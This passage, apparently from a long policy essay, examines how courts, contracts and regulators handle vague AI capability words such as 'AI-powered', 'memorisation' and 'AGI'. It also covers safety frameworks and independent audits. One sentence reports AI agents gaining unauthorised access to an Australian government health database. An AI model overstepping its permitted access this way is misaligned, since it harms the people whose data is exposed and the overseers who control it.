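| Delphia | Its AI used clients' data to help predict which companies would succeed | It did not have the AI abilities it claimed | $225,000 penalty |
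| Global Predictions | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | It could not support the claim | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto | Its drive-through system removed the need for people to take orders | Most orders needed human help | An order to stop, but no fine |
| Nate | Its app used AI to complete online purchases | Contract workers completed them by hand | Civil and criminal fraud charges against the founder in 2025 |

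The SEC (2024) announced the first two settlements together, and its chair said the firms had told clients they were using AI in certain ways "when, in fact, they were not". Neither firm admitted or denied the findings, according to the law firm Kramer Levin. The SEC could compare claims such as "using AI" or "no human needed" with the company's software and staffing records, so none of the four cases depended on a theory of intelligence.

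The SEC also had less to prove than most private investors would. It brought its first two AI-washing cases under sections 206(2) and 206(4) of the Investment Advisers Act, according to Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024). Under section 206(2), the SEC can win by proving negligence. Investors who sue for securities fraud usually have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the falsehood caused their loss.

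Private suits have nevertheless become more common. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, counted 7 AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. These totals cover more than AI washing and can include, for example, suits in which investors say a company hid the risks of its AI business.

In a 2023 ruling in an Ohio case against the lender Upstart, a judge distinguished puffery from factual claims about AI. Upstart used an AI model to decide who could borrow money. The judge treated some general praise, such as calling the model magical, as puffery, but let investors sue over the claim that the model could respond dynamically to changes in the economy. They alleged that it had failed to do so when interest rates rose.

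Investors can check whether a lending model responds "dynamically" to the economy by seeing whether its decisions changed when the economy did, and the answer affects how many loans will default. They cannot test whether the model is "magical", and no sensible investor would base a valuation on that word. "Dynamically" is still vague, since Upstart had not promised a particular speed. The judge decided only that the claim was specific enough for the case to continue, and did not find that Upstart had lied.

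Liability also depends on whether a claim describes the present or the future. US law protects many predictions that come with meaningful warnings, so "our AI will handle most orders by next year" is safer than "our AI handles most orders". A company can't protect a false statement about the present by adding a warning about the future.

### "Learning" and "memorisation" in copyright cases

In copyright cases, the disputed word often comes from the judge, who must describe what happens when a developer trains a model on someone else's work. In two 2025 rulings, courts seem to have reached opposite results by choosing different words.

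In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use, a US copyright exception that allows some copying without permission. He compared the models to a reader who wants to become a writer, and likened the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books.

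In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, an organisation that represents German songwriters sued over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole and don't store particular texts. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that storing them in a model's parameters was a form of copying.

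The court inferred memorisation from the length and complexity of the matching text. Suppose a model that had never seen a song could guess each next word correctly half the time, which is generous. Its chance of getting 50 words in a row right would be

0.5⁵⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁶

or less than one in a quadrillion. For this purpose "memorisation" has a reasonably clear test, since anyone can compare the output with the song. "Learning" has no equivalent test.

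Alsup assumed for the purposes of his ruling that Anthropic's models had memorised the books, in the sense of keeping compressed copies of them, and still found the training lawful. He gave more weight to the fact that the plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies. Anthropic had put filters between the model and its users, and Alsup wrote that the plaintiffs would have a different case if infringing text had reached the public.

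The analogy with human learning wasn't essential either. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court rejected it but also ruled for the developer. He thought teaching children to write was nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works, but the authors had not produced enough evidence that Meta's model harmed the market for their books.

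The law also differed. US judges weigh several factors to decide whether a use is fair, while German judges decide whether the copying falls under one of a limited set of exceptions. The Munich court held that the exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis, did not cover lyrics that stayed in the model.

The word "memorisation" mattered to the remedy in the Munich case against OpenAI. The court found copyright infringement both in the model's memorisation of lyrics and in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI might have dealt with the answers by filtering them, but a filter doesn't remove lyrics from the model, so the memorisation finding puts the model itself at legal risk. The decision was open to appeal.

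In *Bartz*, the source of the books had a greater financial effect than the judge's remarks about learning. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and Judge Alsup ruled that keeping them in a permanent library was not fair use. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. The case covered about 480,000 works, so Anthropic could in theory have owed $72 billion. It agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work.

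### The contract that depended on "AGI"

Companies that sign a contract can agree on what a capability word means instead of leaving it to a court. Microsoft and OpenAI spent years trying to do this with "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it.

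| Date | Test for AGI | Who decides | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | The charter's definition | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to the technology |
| 2023 agreement, as The Information reported | A system able to earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion | The companies | Microsoft's access to the technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI | An independent expert panel has to verify it | When OpenAI stops sharing revenue, and some of Microsoft's research rights |
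| April 2026 | None needed for the payments | Nobody | Payments continue to 2030, up to a cap, whatever progress OpenAI makes |

The first arrangement gave the decision to a party that stood to gain from it, and phrases such as "highly autonomous" and "most economically valuable work" left the board wide discretion. The profit test was an operational definition that accountants could apply, but profit is a poor measure of intelligence, since an ordinary chatbot might pass with enough advertising and a brilliant system would fail if OpenAI gave it away.

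The expert panel removed OpenAI's power to decide alone whether it had reached AGI. But it did not make the term any clearer, so the experts could have agreed on every test result and still disagreed about whether the system was AGI. The companies did, however, reduce what depended on the panel's answer. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if the panel verified AGI. After the April 2026 change, the revenue payments no longer depended on AGI either.

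In a February 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk asked a California judge to declare that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the suit in June, before the judge ruled on the question. Microsoft and OpenAI had expert lawyers and good reason to define AGI clearly, yet they eventually replaced the term with dates and a cap on payments.

### Company leaders' warnings as evidence

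Most plaintiffs in AI washing cases say that a company exaggerated what its AI could do. In November 2026, four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, arguing that AI companies were right about how powerful their technology might become. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI filed the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want a San Francisco judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

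Much of the groups' evidence comes from warnings by the companies' own leaders, and the groups say the companies "are not wrong". The complaint quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites a document Anthropic filed two days earlier for its planned share sale, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

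Courts generally restrict second-hand statements, but they let plaintiffs use a company's own words against it. An AI company's warnings about the dangers of AI could therefore help plaintiffs show that it knew about those dangers. The warnings also make it awkward for the company to argue in court that the dangers are far-fetched.

The companies' strongest reply would be that a forecast about AI in general is not an admission about a particular company's current conduct. Altman's post is from February 2015, before OpenAI existed. Amodei's 25% covers the future of AI as a whole, including what governments and rival companies do with it, so a judge can't use it to estimate one new model's chance of causing a particular harm. Anthropic's warning about insurance describes what "could result" from an incident. Companies have to disclose serious risks when they sell shares, and a clear warning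 also helps them defend themselves if investors later claim they were misled.

A company can know its product is dangerous without breaking the law. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the nonprofits suing frontier AI companies have to show that developing these models is one of those practices and that it cost them money or property. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence. A judge who banned either would have to define it clearly enough for the companies to know what they could still do, and Microsoft and OpenAI's contract shows how difficult that is.

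The companies could add that using warnings as evidence would encourage executives to keep quiet, even though laws such as SB 53 rely on developers to disclose risks. This concern is reasonable but would be a weak basis for excluding the evidence. If a company's warnings could never count against it, the company could announce a danger, ignore it and face no consequences.

The groups have better evidence in what existing AI systems have already done. They cite the Hugging Face breach in July and AI agents gaining unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, but these incidents don't establish that a complete halt is the right remedy. The leaders' warnings would carry more weight in a lawsuit over one such incident, especially if the developer argued that nobody could have foreseen it.

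## Whether vague words weaken or aid accountability

Microsoft and OpenAI eventually removed "AGI" from their payment terms, but many laws depend on words that are just as unclear. Negligence law requires "reasonable" care, and the FTC enforces a ban on "deceptive" practices. Legal scholars and AI policy researchers disagree about whether such words make it harder or easier to hold companies accountable, and they take four main positions.

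### "May consider" and "as appropriate"

Critics of AI safety frameworks argue that vague words let a developer decide after the fact whether it had a duty. Many actions in these frameworks are if-then commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If the condition in such a commitment is unclear, whoever interprets it also decides whether the developer must act.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate"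 for major decisions such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

They accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. Their scores also measure companies' written promises rather than their actions, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their rules since. But a company that copied the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so clearer promises were already possible.

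In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) classify passages of a policy by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action. Only a demand makes the action unavoidable. They found that OpenAI's framework requests some tests and demands none, partly because the document is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That reason is weaker now that California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks.

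Coggins and colleagues also object that OpenAI's chief executive can reject the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI states this power clearly, and replacing every vague threshold with a number would not remove it. Their objection is to the chief executive's discretion, and the remedy is to give someone else a say in the decision.

### Words that a court can read as ordinary people do

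Other writers think unclear words can help enforcement. In *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron discusses value words such as "reasonable" and "excessive". A law that uses them makes people think about their own conduct, which may respect their intelligence more than a precise instruction would.

The practical advantage is that a company can't avoid accountability for a capability claim by choosing a narrow technical meaning for its words. For example, the FTC judged Workado's detector by the kinds of text its customers would check.

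Waldron also sets out the main objection, that people may not apply a value word to themselves in the way that officials later apply it to them. This is a bigger problem for unfamiliar words. Most jurors have driven a car and have some idea what a reasonable driver does, but few have any experience of "long-range autonomy". Ordinary understanding is therefore a better guide to the words in advertisements than to the specialist terms in a safety framework.

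Courts can make a vague word clearer over time. Gennaioli and Ponzetto, in *Optimally Vague Contracts and the Law*, built a mathematical model of contracts in which some judges are biased and some litigants are opportunistic. They found that the best contract still contains vague clauses, and that disputes over these clauses create precedents that help others write more complete contracts. AI companies have benefited less from this process so far because many of the FTC's AI cases ended in settlements, which clarify a word's meaning less than a judgment would.

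### Precise words can be gamed and go out of date

People who distrust precise definitions point out that a company can do exactly what the definition requires and no more. The legal economist Louis Kaplow generally sees advantages in settling a law's content early, but accepts in *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) that detailed rules can help tax evaders, who learn exactly what they have to get around. Uncertainty can make such avoidance harder. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, cite research showing that people game a reward scheme less when they don't know how much weight each performance measure carries.

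AI developers have a similar opportunity when they know a benchmark's questions in advance. But a regulator can publish a precise requirement, such as "at least 90% correct on tax questions", and check it with hidden questions, as NIST does in its testing programme.

Precise words go out of date, but this is also a weaker argument against them than it sounds. Anthropic's tests for automated research stopped being informative as its models improved, and the EU's compute threshold will fit less well as training methods change. But Kaplow argues that legislators can revise a detailed rule, as they often do with tax law, and that people benefit from its guidance in the meantime. A vague requirement can change without anyone announcing it, which makes it harder to follow.

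### Who interprets the word, and from what evidence

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, asks when lawmakers should settle what a law requires. With a "rule", they do so before people act, for example by listing the chemicals a factory must not release. With a legal "standard", they might ban "hazardous" chemicals and leave a court to decide later which ones are hazardous. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards cost more each time a company or judge applies them.

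If a rule costs an extra F to write and saves s each time someone applies it, it is cheaper overall after n uses when

n × s > F

If a regulator spends $2 million defining "tested" for AI products, and the definition saves each seller $10,000 in legal advice, it pays for itself once more than 200 sellers have used it. Only a handful of developers need to know what "long-range autonomy" means, so the savings on legal advice give less reason to define that term. But Kaplow also counts the effect on behaviour, and one wrong decision about an autonomous model could cost far more than any legal advice.

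SB 53 leaves developers to write their own thresholds. Developers carry the burden of writing a clear definition, but much of the trouble caused by an unclear one falls on regulators and the public, so developers have too little reason to be clear.

Kaplow's work also supports the fourth position, that wording matters less than who interprets it and what evidence they have. Kaplow writes that the analysis depends on how much people know about a law's content in advance, "not upon the wording of legal commands". For example, if everyone expects courts to rely on a particular government study of hazardous chemicals, a vague ban works almost like a list of specific chemicals.

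*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent experts with access to confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security. A company that uses an audited model could then show that it took reasonable care before any harm occurred, instead of relying only on arguments made afterwards.

Evidence matters even when the wording is precise. If a developer promises to test a model on 1,000 questions but keeps no results, nobody can tell whether it ran the test. Wording matters too, because even a good interpreter can't fully make up for bad wording. For example, METR found it hard to interpret Anthropic's staff survey partly because some staff had a different threshold in mind.

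### Why the size of the penalty matters

An unclear law can make companies take too little care or too much. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, an FTC working paper that preceded their better-known article of 1986, show why. Let x be the amount of risk a company takes, L(x) the expected harm to others, and F(x) the probability that a court holds the company liable for all of that harm. If x* is the best level of risk for society as a whole, taking slightly more risk changes the company's expected profit at a rate of

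[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which harm and the probability of liability rise with risk. The part before the minus sign is the extra harm that the company expects not to pay for, because it may escape liability. The part after it is the cost of being more likely to have to pay for everything. If the result is positive, the company takes too much risk. If it is negative, the company is too cautious, like a doctor who orders unnecessary tests for fear of a lawsuit.

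An invented example shows both outcomes with a fixed penalty. A company can spend 0, 10 or 20 on evidence for a capability claim, and the right amount is 10. A clear rule requires the company to spend 10, and the regulator always punishes it for spending less. Under a vague rule, the probability of punishment is 0.8 if the company spends nothing, 0.4 if it spends 10 and 0.1 if it spends 20. The table gives the company's total expected cost, which is its spending plus the probability of punishment times the penalty.

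| Spending | Vague rule, penalty of 15 | Vague rule, penalty of 60 | Clear rule, penalty of 15 | Clear rule, penalty of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 48 | 15 | 60 |
| 10 | 16 | 34 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 21.5 | 26 | 20 | 20 |

Under the vague rule, the company does best by spending nothing if the penalty is 15 and by spending 20 if the penalty is 60. Under the clear rule, it spends 10 in both cases.

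A vague rule can also produce the right result if the penalty is set correctly. Raising spending from 0 to 10 lowers the probability of punishment by 0.4, which is worth the money if the penalty is above 25. Raising it from 10 to 20 lowers the probability by another 0.3, which is worth the money only if the penalty is above about 33. If the penalty is between those figures, the company spends 10. But a regulator would have to know the probabilities to find that range.

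The example assumes that the company knows the probabilities too, cares only about its average cost and gets no other benefit from the evidence. It also assumes that the regulator catches and penalizes every violation of the clear rule. If the regulator caught only half of them, a penalty of 15 would cost the company 7.5 on average, so the company would break the rule rather than spend 10.

SB 53 may be closer to the low-penalty case, because its maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A developer might still fear several penalties at once or damage to its reputation.

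### When companies differ

The example involves only one company, so it leaves out an advantage of vague rules. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued in *Weighing the Value of Vagueness* (1994) that vague law leads people to comply in different ways, which can be better than uniform behaviour when their circumstances differ.

Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci develop a related idea. Under a clear rule, many companies do exactly the minimum. Under a vague one, no level of care is completely safe, so each company weighs the cost of doing more against the chance of punishment. If the penalty in the example is 30, the original company spends 10. A second company that can gather the same evidence at half the cost gathers twice as much as the original company, because its expected costs for the three amounts are 24, 17 and 13. Under the clear rule, both would gather only the required amount.

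Companies may also judge what is "reasonable" partly from their own situation. A company that finds testing cheap is likely to assume that others do too, and therefore that the law expects a lot of testing. This theoretical result depends on a court or regulator deciding what the word requires, so it gives little reason to let a developer define the word for itself.

### What changes if the company writes the rule

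The company in the example would choose the clear rule over the vague one, because the clear rule costs it 10 instead of 12 or 26. It would prefer vague wording only if that made punishment less likely. For example, if looser wording halved all three probabilities, a company facing a penalty of 15 could spend nothing and expect to pay 6.

A company could benefit even more from a clear rule that requires no evidence than from a vague one. Developers have a similar option under SB 53, and OpenAI's legal framework omits the automatic halt that appears in its Preparedness Framework. Clear wording therefore doesn't protect the public if the company also decides how much to promise.

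Contract law discourages unclear wording through a rule called *contra proferentem*, Latin for "against the one who puts it forward". Under section 1654 of California's Civil Code, if other methods don't resolve an uncertainty, courts interpret the contract against the party that caused it. The rule is most useful to people such as insurance customers, who have no say in the wording. In the example, the rule makes the company more likely to be punished for vague wording, which gives it a reason to be clear.

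The rule probably doesn't apply directly to a published safety framework, which is not normally a contract with the public because nobody has agreed to it or given anything in return. SB 53 makes frameworks enforceable but doesn't require courts to interpret them against the developer. If it did, and a court found both readings of OpenAI's autonomy passage reasonable, the court would adopt the critics' reading.

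There is a good case for extending the rule, because the public has no part in drafting frameworks and the developer can easily clarify a sentence before publishing it. A developer could object that nobody should be penalized without fair warning of what the law requires, but that objection is weaker when the developer wrote the words. A more serious drawback is that developers might respond by promising less.

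A business or government agency could make a developer's framework part of its purchase contract without waiting for legislation. Courts could then interpret ambiguous wording against the developer that drafted it, although they do this less readily when both sides negotiated the wording. Advertising law already treats ambiguous claims in a similar way.

### Defining terms and freezing the definitions

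The easiest remedy is to define a capability word beside the claim that uses it. "98% correct on 500 tax questions written by our staff" takes little more space than "98% accurate" and gives a buyer much more information. As with Pieces's hallucination rate, the company can choose a definition that suits its product, but competitors and journalists can at least check the claim.

A company can also choose its definition after seeing the results. Suppose an AI agent has a 30% chance of meeting each of four plausible definitions of "autonomous", and the four results are independent. If the company commits to one definition before testing, it has a 30% chance of being able to use the word. If it picks afterwards, the chance that at least one definition fits is

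1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

or 76%. Freezing the definition before testing prevents this, but it can leave a company stuck with a bad definition. A reasonable compromise is to let the company change the definition if it explains why and reports the results under both versions. Such explanations have often been missing. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

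### Naming an outside interpreter

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which differ in how much auditors can see and how much they have to trust the company.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually weeks to a few months | Tests of the model and the company's own statements | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice |
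| 2 | Months at least | Repeats of some company tests, internal records and staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | Full access to models, records and staff | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous | Independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Very little that they consider likely |

In January 2026 they recommended Level 1 for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible but might become so in 2027 with enough investment.

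Two of their proposals directly concern capability words. The first is that auditors should be able to set their own measures and criteria, so that a developer does not decide alone what counts as a dangerous ability. The second is that an audit's findings should expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model. This would stop a company from advertising a new model as "independently audited" because of an old audit.

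Auditors' conclusions can still contain vague words. One sample conclusion for Level 1 is that auditors found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", where both "reliably" and "novel" have borderline cases. A sample conclusion for Level 2 is that auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. This is easier to check but gives less information about what the model can do.

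Audits take money and staff time, and they expose confidential information to more people. If only some developers take part, the more responsible ones bear burdens that their competitors avoid. An auditor who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please that developer. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of US public companies.

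Asking an outsider to approve a claim in advance can make vague wording more attractive. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), greater legal uncertainty benefits a company that seeks approval from a cautious regulator. The regulator approves only proposals that seem to exceed the requirement by a wide margin, and a mediocre proposal is more likely to seem that good when the requirement is vague. Auditors who approve capability claims could have the same problem, so developers would still need to define their terms.

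### Reserving words by law

A legislature can reserve a word for products that meet a set test, as Britain allows ministers to do for self-driving vehicles. Officials get much of the information they need to write such a test from the companies they regulate. *General and Specific Legal Rules* (Mahoney and Sanchirico, 2004) models how companies lobby over rules. When each activity has its own rule, each company pushes for a lenient one, because it bears the full cost of taking care and gets only a small share of the benefit. If a single rule covers everyone, a company that lobbies for leniency also weakens the rule that protects it from others. The model assumes that lawmakers take companies' statements at face value, so it may exaggerate the problem.

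By this reasoning, AI developers would have more influence over a legal definition of "reasoning model" than over a general ban on deceptive claims. The general ban also protects developers when they buy from other companies. But it will fit some products badly, and each time the regulator brings a case, it has to show what buyers took the claim to mean.
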